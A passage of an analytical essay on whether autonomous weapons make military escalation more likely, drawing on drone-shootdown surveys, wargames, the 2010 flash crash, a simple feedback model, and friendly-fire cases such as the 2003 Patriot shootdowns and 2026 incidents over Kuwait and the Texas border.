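|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg's officers, airstrike | 21.1% | 57.1% (pilot killed) | 2.7 times |
| Lin-Greenberg's public sample, airstrike on a weak rival | 9.9% | 30% (pilot killed) | 3.0 times |
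| Lin-Greenberg's public sample, airstrike on a strong rival | 6.4% | 23.5% (pilot killed) | 3.7 times |
| CNAS's American sample, shooting down the next plane | 23% | 64% | 2.8 times |

On these figures, about three times as many incidents would cancel the benefit. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's study were five times as likely to shoot down a drone as a crewed aircraft. If that made shootdowns five times as common, and the officers' other answers held, the expected number of strikes would rise by about 85%.

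The CNAS survey suggests the opposite. About 52% of its American respondents approved of sending drones into disputed airspace, and about 42% approved of sending crewed aircraft. For a rival's aircraft, 72% would shoot down a drone and 45% a crewed plane. Together, these figures imply about twice as many shootdowns but roughly 30% less escalation. Neither result is a forecast, because approval by respondents is not the same as government behaviour. A forecast would need data on how much more often governments actually send drones and shoot at them.

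The calculation also treats incidents as independent, which they may not be. Repeated losses could exhaust a government's patience, as Lin-Greenberg concedes, or they could become routine. Strikes also differ in seriousness, since one that starts a war matters more than a dozen that don't.

Alnajar's main criticism of the book is that Lin-Greenberg never weighs the two effects against each other to judge their net effect on violence. The book's systematic case studies also end in May 2022, so they leave out Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 and most of the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah that autumn. Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones narrow the range of settlements rivals would accept. If each side loses less by fighting, it has less reason to compromise. A machine may also deter less for the same reason that its loss provokes less anger, and the RAND wargame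 likewise suggested that crewed systems may deter better.

### When software fires or flies

The aircraft in these wargames and surveys were either crewed or remotely piloted, and nobody told the participants that a machine had decided to fire. Losing a drone to an automatic defence should still provoke less anger than losing a crew, because only a machine is lost.

The effect on the need to weaken the rival is harder to predict. An automatic defence that has fired once will probably fire again in the same circumstances. The losing side could keep its drones away, as one wargame team proposed, or decide it has to destroy the battery. The rival might also blame a malfunction, which could help both governments avoid further escalation if the losing side believed it.

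Automatic defences could also weaken restraint. Officers are far more reluctant to fire at a crewed aircraft than at a drone. Unless its designers gave it a way to tell them apart, a weapon that reacts only to speed and heading would shoot down both equally readily, and crewed losses are the ones that lead to strikes.

If the lost drone was choosing its own actions, its owner could say that the software had made a mistake and decide not to retaliate. The other side might not accept that excuse. Only one of the four wargame teams that faced an intruding drone discussed whether it might be lost or malfunctioning, and all four were prepared to shoot it down. An autonomous drone may also carry software that its owner wants to keep out of a rival's hands. CNA notes that sensitive technology can justify an operation to recover or destroy the wreckage, even when there is no crew to recover.

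Researchers do not seem to have tested any of this directly. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments with Americans, varying how much autonomy a weapon had and measuring support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed its operators when a mistake killed civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* extends the work on public support beyond the United States. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) compares how credible people find automated nuclear threats and threats that leave the decision to a person. None of these studies measured retaliation after the loss of a machine. Lin-Greenberg told Dizikes that greater autonomy was among the field's many unanswered questions. A first test could reuse the Katunia scenario and change only whether software flew the drone and whether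 software fired the missile.

Even that experiment would give people time to reconsider, and restraint may depend on that time. The wargame teams had half an hour, and one of them used it to decide against a strike. Trump cancelled his strike with less than an hour to spare. Two automatic systems firing at each other would give people no such time unless their designers had built in a pause.

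## Can automatic responses build on each other faster than people can stop them?

Analysts took the term "flash war" from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another within moments and share prices collapsed. They fear that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict in the same way. The fear is reasonable in outline, but it depends on an assumption about how strongly each machine responds, and nobody has yet tested that assumption on real weapons.

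### The argument, premise by premise

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he warned that accidents between fast autonomous weapons could make a conflict spiral out of control. With what other writers have added, the argument runs like this:

1. Forces that react faster have an advantage, so rivals keep handing decisions to machines.
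2. Machines on both sides then react to each other before a person can intervene.
3. Nobody can find out in advance how they will react, because neither side can test its software against the other's.
4. Each reaction tends to be stronger than the action that set it off.
5. No outside authority can halt the fighting.

Militaries could plausibly race each other for speed. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre repeated a question from Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre expects strong pressure to take people out of the loop, at least in some kinds of fighting. But he also says American officers still value human judgement, and that it may take several decades for machines to outpace people across a whole war. Automated missile defences,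 such as those on US warships, have existed since at least the 1980s, but forces have rarely used their automatic modes in combat.

Testing is also difficult, because a weapon may perform well in trials and then meet an enemy system that its designers have never seen. In a 2018 paper on military AI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, called interactions between deployed systems the greatest risk of all and described them as "extremely complex, impossible to model".

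The conclusion depends most on the premise that reactions grow stronger, but this premise gets the least attention. Speed alone does not make a war bigger, because two machines that answered every shot with a weaker one would end the fight just as quickly.

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton compare fighting between autonomous systems to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by acting aggressively whatever the other does, but when both act aggressively, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Software built to win battles might escalate for the same reason.

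Burgess Laird, who contributed to RAND's 2020 report on deterrence, adds that autonomous weapons may fail to recognize restraint. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Russia Matters, 2020), he writes that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might press the attack if the enemy eased off to make room for talks.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes the extreme case in a hypothetical story. Governments program their red lines into huge drone fleets, which retaliate with too much force. Each counterattack crosses another of the opponent's red lines and triggers a bigger counterattack, until the war has killed almost everybody.

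### Twenty minutes in May

The flash crash began when a trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an algorithm began selling contracts. High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and resell within fractions of a second, passed contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

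By 2:45, it had sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that, across the market, investors reducing their holdings had sold a net 80,000 contracts since 2:32, while those adding to theirs had bought only 50,000. Orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

At 2:45:28, the E-mini hit its lowest price of the day and the exchange's "stop logic" paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade (IFM, 2011). Buyers came back, the price steadied, and the E-mini began to recover, followed by SPY. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with the rally that restored the market that day.

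But the algorithm kept selling until 2:51. If it sold all 75,000 contracts, it sold about 40,000 of them in those last six minutes, roughly two and a half times as fast as before, while prices were rising. So the exchange only had to give everyone else a moment to respond, without stopping the program that had started the trouble.

The pause did not protect every market. A second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45 in individual shares, where some placeholder quotes let valuable shares sell for a penny. CME Group later called for an end to such quotes.

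People also played a larger part than is usually said. A person chose an algorithm with no price limit. Brown, Gould and Hamilton call high-frequency algorithms the primary drivers of the crash, but they also note that investors made the fall worse by selling during it. The regulators, however, traced the crash's start to the one big sale.

### What would a trading halt be in war?

The pause worked because one company ran the market and could stop everyone at once. No one has that control over a battlefield, and Scharre says there is no way "to call timeout" in war.

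Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a treaty that would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker. Negotiators would agree on a measure of escalation, based on indicators such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the fighting escalated too quickly by that measure, the breakers would suspend or scale back attacks on all sides. Reconnaissance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

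An aggressor could try to stay just below the limit while seizing what it wanted. The three authors acknowledge this and would let defenders respond in proportion, but accept that defenders may lose some short engagements. Trust is a harder problem because each government would have to believe that its rival's weapons would stop, and it could not inspect their software without learning how to defeat them. The political outlook is also poor. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign even a joint declaration at a 2026 summit on military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

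There is also no profit in stopping a fight between two fleets, as there is in buying during a market crash. When prices fall far enough, someone can make money by buying, and that ends the fall.

Exchanges can also cancel trades that were obviously mistakes, whereas a military cannot undo a missile strike. CME Group asked for clearer rules on when to cancel trades. A five-second pause may have been enough in 2010 partly because the sudden fall did not reflect any equally sudden news. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major event. In a war, the first exchange of fire is a major event, and a government that paused to assess it might find good reason to keep fighting.

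### A simple feedback model

Suppose two sides respond to each other automatically. Side A answers any hostile action with one a times as large, and side B answers with one b times as large. If B starts with an action of size x, A's response has size ax and B's next action has size abx. Each full exchange multiplies the intensity by ab, so after n exchanges it is (ab)ⁿ times the starting level. The clash grows if ab is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

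Suppose both sides hit back 20% harder than they were hit, so a = b = 1.2. Each exchange then multiplies the intensity by 1.44, and ten exchanges multiply it by about 38. If every response takes 30 seconds, ten exchanges take ten minutes.

Now suppose each side's response is 10% weaker than the action it answers, so that a = b = 0.9. After ten exchanges, the intensity is down to about 12% of the starting level. The clash dies out, but it still does harm, because the actions add up to ten times the size of the first one.

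The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured a or b for real weapons. In the table, the first action has size 1 and each response takes 30 seconds unless otherwise noted.

| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| a = b = 1.2 | Intensity of 38 after ten minutes |
| a = b = 0.9 | Intensity of 0.12 after ten minutes |
| a = 1.2, b = 0.8 | Intensity of 0.66 after ten minutes |
| a = b = 1.2, but A takes five minutes over each response | Intensity of 1.44 after ten minutes |
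| a = b = 1.2, but no response by A may exceed 5 | Levels off after about five minutes, with A at 5 and B at 6 |
| a = b = 1.2, and each side has 30 units of ammunition | A runs out after six and a half minutes |

Restraint by one side can be enough to make a clash fade. If A always hits back 20% harder, the clash still fades as long as b is below about 0.83 (1 divided by 1.2). This is encouraging for a government that can control only its own software, although it would have to accept hitting back with less force than it received.

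A delay gives people time to intervene, but it doesn't weaken the responses. If A takes five minutes over each response, ten exchanges take 55 minutes but still multiply the intensity by 38. The delay only helps if somebody uses it to choose a weaker response, much as traders used the five-second pause to enter new orders.

A cap on force stops the growth, even if only one side has it. In the table, B has no cap, but it levels off because A's responses stop getting bigger. The fighting then continues at that level until someone ends it or the ammunition runs out.

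Limited ammunition does not reliably stop escalation. Doubling each side's stock to 60 units keeps A firing for only two more minutes, because the last few salvos use most of the supply. But a side that has emptied its automatic batteries may still have other weapons, and its leaders could feel pressure to use them.

Human reaction time also matters in the model. Suppose people need five minutes to understand what is happening and switch their systems off. If each response takes 30 seconds, a clash with a = b = 1.2 grows about sixfold in that time. If each takes five seconds, it would grow about 56,000-fold, which no arsenal could sustain. Beyond a certain speed, then, caps or empty magazines end the fight before people can stop it.

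The same arithmetic applies to the May 2010 algorithm. It sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its own sales could keep increasing its later sales only if each contract it sold changed hands more than about 11 times within a minute (1 divided by 0.09). Below that rate, it would speed up only if other trading added volume, so a rule that is stable on its own can become unstable alongside certain other traders.

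Real weapons would respond less smoothly than this because most rules have thresholds. A machine might ignore ten provocations and respond fully to the eleventh. A single number for intensity also does not show any horizontal escalation.

### RAND's 2020 wargame

RAND explored this question with human players in the wargame behind *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Yuna Huh Wong, the report's lead author, described the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). It is set in a future where China is the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems.

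The robots escalated the fighting in ways that people did not expect and could not manage, until people died. "It was a different game after that," Wong said. The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring or even noticing.

RAND concludes that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. "Inadvertent" fits the definition used so far if the players meant to use their systems but not to cross the lines that the systems crossed. The deaths also seem to have changed the players' attitude more than the loss of machines had, which agrees with Lin-Greenberg's experiments on remotely piloted drones. A clash between machines may therefore stay tolerable for a while and then become much more dangerous once it kills people.

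The players' use of autonomy settings to show resolve has a logic. A government that lets its weapons fire by themselves has given up some of its ability to back down, so the rival has to be the one to avoid a clash. But the signal only works if the rival can see the setting, and a drone looks the same from outside in every mode. The signal also works by making the situation more dangerous. In the feedback model, a higher setting shortens the response time and may raise *a* too.

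Such a signal may be hard to withdraw. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, leaders tighten their drones' rules during negotiations to appear tough, and later cannot reverse the fighting without appearing weak. RAND's players, who were not following a script, did something close to tightening the rules to appear tough.

The wargame can show that a chain of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is. It was a single exploratory game, with no second version in which slower machines faced the same crisis, so researchers can't separate the effect of speed from that of the scenario or the players. Such games also depend on their organisers' assumptions. Unless real weapons software takes part, people decide beforehand or during play how fast the machines react and what they do.

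Timothy Heath, another RAND researcher, argues in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023) that combat games are useful for studying military problems, but that analysts should be wary of using them to study escalation control because political questions require different information.

CSIS used a stronger design in early 2023, running crisis games as a randomised trial. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and the organisers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. Human decisions remained central in these games. However, the games tested how people respond to the idea of a rival with AI, so they provide little evidence about two machines that are already shooting at each other.

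### Flight times and permission to attack

One reply to the flash-war argument is that weapons take time to travel. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second needs about 33 minutes to cover 100 kilometres. If each side waits for the other's drones to arrive before it responds, and takes 30 seconds to decide, ten exchanges with one strike by each side last more than 11 hours. Removing the decision time would shorten that by only about 1.5%. People could take several minutes over every decision without slowing the war much.

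Flight time slows the exchange of fire only if the machines wait for impact before responding. An automatic system could respond as soon as it detected a launch, and the two sides might then fire everything they had before the first drone landed. Flight time would still delay the damage and give people a chance to recall weapons or make them self-destruct, if the designers had included a way to do this and the radio link still worked.

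Fast decisions matter most when a weapon takes effect almost immediately, as with jammers, lasers, automated attacks across computer networks, and guns at close range. Ukrainian gun crews, for example, may have six seconds to hit a jet-powered drone. Except for network attacks, these weapons have a short reach, which limits how far a runaway clash could spread by itself.

Another reply is that a system can be allowed to defend automatically without being allowed to attack automatically. A warship in automatic mode can shoot down incoming missiles without having to fire back at the ship that launched them. In the model, a purely defensive system has a = 0, because nothing it fires lands on the other side. Two ships whose only automatic weapons are defensive in this way cannot start a fight with each other by themselves.

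The distinction is less clear when the incoming object is a reconnaissance drone that has not attacked anyone. The side that shoots it down is defending itself, but the other side may see this as an attack. Commanders also have a reason to extend the permission to launchers, since destroying one protects a ship better than shooting down its missiles one at a time. Still, limiting the permission is probably the most practical answer to the flash-war argument, because it removes the feedback without slowing the defence.

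Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that governments would give machines that much freedom, at least for nuclear weapons. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want reliable weapons that they control.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, the nearest thing to an automatic nuclear response, is some evidence for this view. By most accounts, it was deployed during the Cold War and was supposed to contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send out the order by rocket, so the authority would still have rested with people. Experts disagree about how the system functioned and whether it was ever fully deployed.

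People can also decide not to respond when a fixed rule would require it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and thought that an attack with only five missiles made no sense. He told his superiors it was a malfunction, though he later said he had thought the odds were 50/50. The alarm was false. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have rejected the warning. Petrov could hold back partly because he had minutes to think.

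Automation could even give people more time. Horowitz points out that if software spots a launch sooner, leaders have longer to consider how to respond. But a faster automatic launch leaves them less time, so the effect of speed depends on which step gets faster.

Speed can also be dangerous without a runaway loop between machines. Laird expects a government that faces very fast weapons to fear a sudden and decisive attack, which would tempt it to strike first. Horowitz adds that the fear of losing a conventional war too quickly could push nuclear powers to give commanders launch authority in advance, or to launch on warning of an attack. In both cases, people escalate because of what they think the machines might do. Since this requires only that leaders be afraid, it seems more plausible in the near term than a war in which machines do all the escalating.

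### Has it ever happened?

No flash war is on record. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the conditions for one have hardly existed, even over Ukraine.

Trading programs in financial markets interact all day, so even rare kinds of failure eventually occur, and regulators can reconstruct them second by second from the records. Autonomous weapons have no comparable history. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, and the evidence on conventional autonomous weapons fighting each other is not much better.

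The accidents that automatic defences have caused so far were simpler than this kind of escalation. In 2003, for example, American Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft and killed aircrew, without any exchange between opposing automatic systems.

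## What happens when a machine fires at the wrong target?

A single weapon can start a crisis by firing at the wrong target, even without a chain of automatic reactions. Any escalation that follows is accidental. In the best-documented cases, from 2003 and 2026, the shot hit the shooter's own side or an ally, and no conflict followed. These cases help explain how identification fails, but they are poor evidence of how a rival would react.

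### Telling friend from foe

Military aircraft identify themselves with a coded transponder, part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station or another aircraft sends a signal, and the transponder replies automatically. IFF has five modes, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). All coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes it much harder for an enemy to fake.

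A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence only weakly suggests an enemy, because the aircraft may be neutral or may be a friend whose transponder has failed.

Commanders also set routes, heights and speeds for returning aircraft, and anything that keeps to them is probably friendly. Operators can call a pilot by radio, or judge an object by its shape, speed and heading on radar.

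At closer range, software can compare a camera image with the examples it learned from in training. It can be badly wrong and still report near-certainty. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment in which a neural network classified images as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, although the images looked like static or wavy lines to people.

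Many of these identification methods fail with small drones. Few carry a military transponder, which adds weight and cost and could expose secret codes if an enemy recovered the wreck. Soldiers launch them at short notice without a flight plan. A small drone can resemble a bird or a balloon on radar, and a camera may not show which side it belongs to because both sides can fly the same commercial model. An opponent may also deceive the sensors.

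### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a very accurate system can be wrong about half the objects it flags as hostile. Suppose it tracks 1,000 objects, 10 of them hostile, and flags 99% of the hostile ones and 1% of the others. On average, it flags 9.9 hostile objects and 9.9 of the other 990, so half of its flags are wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 objects are hostile, the same system flags 495 of them and 5 of the others, so only 1% of its flags are wrong.

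Only the base rate, the share of tracked objects that are hostile, has changed. A flag multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 99 (the 99% detection rate divided by the 1% false alarm rate). If 10 of 1,000 objects are hostile, the odds are 1 to 99 before a flag and even after it. If 500 are hostile, a flag raises the odds from even to 99 to 1.

During a tense peace, perhaps none of the 1,000 objects is about to attack, but the system would still flag ten of them by mistake.

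Designers can require stronger evidence before the system flags an object, but it will then miss more hostile objects. The table compares the setting above with a hypothetical stricter one that flags 90% of hostile objects and 0.1% of the others.

| Hostile objects among 1,000 | Loose setting: attackers missed | Loose setting: others flagged | Strict setting: attackers missed | Strict setting: others flagged |
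|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.5 |

With 500 attackers, the strict setting lets 45 more of them through and prevents only four or five wrong shots. With ten attackers, it lets about one more through and prevents nine wrong shots. The strict setting therefore suits a crisis, where a looser one is dangerous, but it could be disastrous on the first day of a war. Somebody has to notice that the situation has changed and switch the setting in time.

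Armed forces have orders that set when crews may fire. UPI (2003) described three for the American Patriot air-defence system. "Weapons free" lets crews fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, "weapons tight" lets them fire only at targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" lets them fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons free" would be reckless near a rival's border in peacetime, because the rival's aircraft do not carry friendly codes and crews would be allowed to fire at any of them.

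The example also assumes that mistakes are independent. Scharre points out that identical weapons are likely to share a software flaw, so many could fail at once. An autonomous weapon might also keep firing at the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. If a camera were as accurate as the radar in the example and made unrelated mistakes, a matching result from it would raise even odds to 99 to 1. An operator who only looks at the symbol the computer has put on the screen adds very little evidence.

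### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to distinguish a few Iraqi missiles from thousands of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile. The Patriots probably destroyed all nine missiles, but they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

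John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the army's study of how its crews had performed. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he calculated that two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, which is 200 times lower than the 1% in the example. Keeping wrong engagements to 1% of the total would have required a rate of about one mistake in 450,000 sorties. These rates are rough because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several.

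The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply, and fired.

A British board of inquiry concluded that the jet's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The missile battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which would have given it another way to identify friendly aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types instead of just the ones Iraq was known to have, and the descending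 jet met those criteria. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The computer had already counted the missing reply as a reason to classify the object as a missile, so the crew's query was hardly independent evidence. Stricter orders might not have saved the Tornado either, because even "weapons hold" permits self-defence and the crew thought they were defending themselves. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed, but considered the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

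Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, to give people a second look before anything fired. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track in April, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed the F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

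CENTCOM's account puts more weight on human error. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that CENTCOM investigators found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Both accounts may be right, since the operators could have believed it was a missile while the software fired before anyone had decided to shoot. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch, which Hawley thought unfair.

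The inquiries largely agree about the automation. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board also found that the Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. It recommended giving operators more control.

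Hawley traces the problem back to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode, which came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War then made the army complacent. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but crew training did not include this information.

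Hawley had argued against relying on the automatic mode since 1992, so he had a personal stake in the conclusion. But the Defense Science Board independently reached much the same one. It also counted a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy battery.

### Three fighters over Kuwait

People make the same kind of mistake with little automation involved. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM attributed the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

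Later reports point to a pilot, although that wording suggests missiles fired from the ground. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal story, according to which a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 launched three missiles and hit all three jets. The Journal relied on three people familiar with initial reports of the incident. The damage to one of the jets fits this account. So does the survival of all the crews, because a fighter's missiles tend to have smaller warheads than large ground-launched ones.

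Iranian pilots claimed some of the credit on state television in June, saying that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait from two F-5 fighters and that the confusion led a Kuwaiti jet to fire on the Americans. Binnie (2026) reports their claim in *Iran conflict 2026* and notes that the story of the lone F/A-18 remains uncorroborated.

It is still unclear why the pilot fired, if it was a pilot who did. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force pilot said that a pilot normally queries the other aircraft's transponder first and, if there is no friendly reply, identifies it by eye. Even an aircraft with its transponder off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. The former pilot called the incident "perplexing" because allied pilots train to prevent such errors, and said an F-15E is hard to mistake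 for an Iranian aircraft.

Kuwaiti forces were on edge, however. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. Attacks like that raise the number of hostile objects a defender expects to see, and with it the temptation to shoot at doubtful ones. Similar circumstances surrounded two other American losses:

- In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Its carrier group had been under fire from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, as described in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.
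- On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Iranian forces had launched several drones and missiles beforehand, according to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*.

If the Journal's account is right, the Kuwaiti pilot also repeated the mistake twice before anything stopped him, much as Scharre fears an autonomous weapon would. But a pilot's mistakes are more limited in scale, because he carries only a few missiles and his confusion does not automatically spread to the other pilots in the air force.

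### A laser on the Texas border

In February 2026, the US military used a laser to destroy a small US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. This is the only case here in which an uncrewed aircraft is known to have been destroyed, so it comes closest to one machine wrongly attacking another.

It was the second incident with such a weapon that month. Earlier in February, CBP personnel near El Paso had fired a LOCUST, an AeroVironment laser lent by the army, at what they thought was a Mexican drug cartel's drone. The White House insisted that it was one. Several news organisations reported that it was a Mylar party balloon, according to *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense* (Altman, 2026). *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press story, says the laser hit nothing.

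The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not finished assessing the laser's danger to other aircraft. On 10 February, it ordered El Paso's airport closed to flights for ten days, the Daily Herald reported. The FAA lifted the order about eight hours later, after the White House intervened, according to *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents* (Shepardson, 2026).

The Fort Hancock shot followed on 25 February, though Funk and Toropin date it to 26 February. The Pentagon, CBP and the FAA said in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that the weapon was again a LOCUST and that the FAA extended flight restrictions in the area until 24 June.

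The statement does not make clear whether a person chose the target and fired or whether software handled part of that process. In El Paso, CBP personnel made the decision to fire, which makes a human decision at Fort Hancock plausible, but that is a guess. Either way, better image recognition might not have helped. The target was a drone, and the military needed to know whose it was, which CBP could have told them. Three senior Democrats in Congress blamed poor coordination between the agencies.

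The base rate is hard to establish on this border. Officials told Congress that sensors had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of it in the last six months of 2024, or about 4,500 a month. The Pentagon cites more than 1,000 incursions a month. If most of the 4,500 were harmless, a system that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would make a few dozen mistakes a month.

In April, the FAA and the Pentagon concluded in a safety assessment that a drone-destroying laser did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft", according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026). A laser that is safe for airliners can still hit the wrong drone.

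| Case | What the weapon hit | Who or what decided to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, March 2003 | British Tornado, two dead | The crew, relying on the computer's classification |
| Patriot, April 2003 | US F/A-18, one dead | Software, after an order to prepare (Hawley), or operators who saw a missile (CENTCOM) |
| Kuwait, March 2026 | Three US F-15Es, no deaths | Reportedly one Kuwaiti pilot |
| El Paso, February 2026 | A balloon, a drone or nothing | CBP personnel |
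| Fort Hancock, February 2026 | A small CBP drone | Not made public |

### Why nobody shot back

Retaliation would have made no sense in any of these cases. The United States and Britain fought on the same side in 2003, and the United States and Kuwait were in effect fighting on the same side in 2026. At Fort Hancock, the American government owned both the laser and the drone.

Between allies, the relationship seems to matter more than the number of deaths. Three airmen died in 2003, and Britain responded to the loss of two of them with an inquiry, so a low death toll does not explain the restraint. The surveys and wargames on lost drones suggest that deaths matter a great deal between rivals.

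Allies can also find out what happened. The British board examined the Tornado's wreckage, its flight data and statements from American witnesses. It said it could not have formed such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. Kuwait acknowledged its mistake the same day, and CENTCOM responded by thanking Kuwaiti forces for their support.

Friendly fire is a poor test of escalation between rivals because it hits the shooter's own side. The absence of wars among such cases is therefore almost no evidence of how rivals would react. Scharre lists "unintended escalation in a crisis" among the possible results of a wrong shot, but his argument is about what could happen and isn't based on a real case.

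### If the victim were a rival

Suppose an automatic battery near a disputed border misclassified a rival's patrol aircraft as an incoming missile and destroyed it. The two sides would share no identification friend or foe (IFF) codes, so the battery would have to infer the aircraft's intent from its flight path, the kind of evidence that led the Patriot to misclassify an aircraft in March 2003.

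The rival would then have to decide whether the shot was an accident. The best proof would be the battery's software and records, but its owner would be reluctant to show them to a rival. Even the United States kept the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot secret. Apologizing to a rival is also harder, because it means admitting fault in a dispute where each side already accuses the other of aggression.

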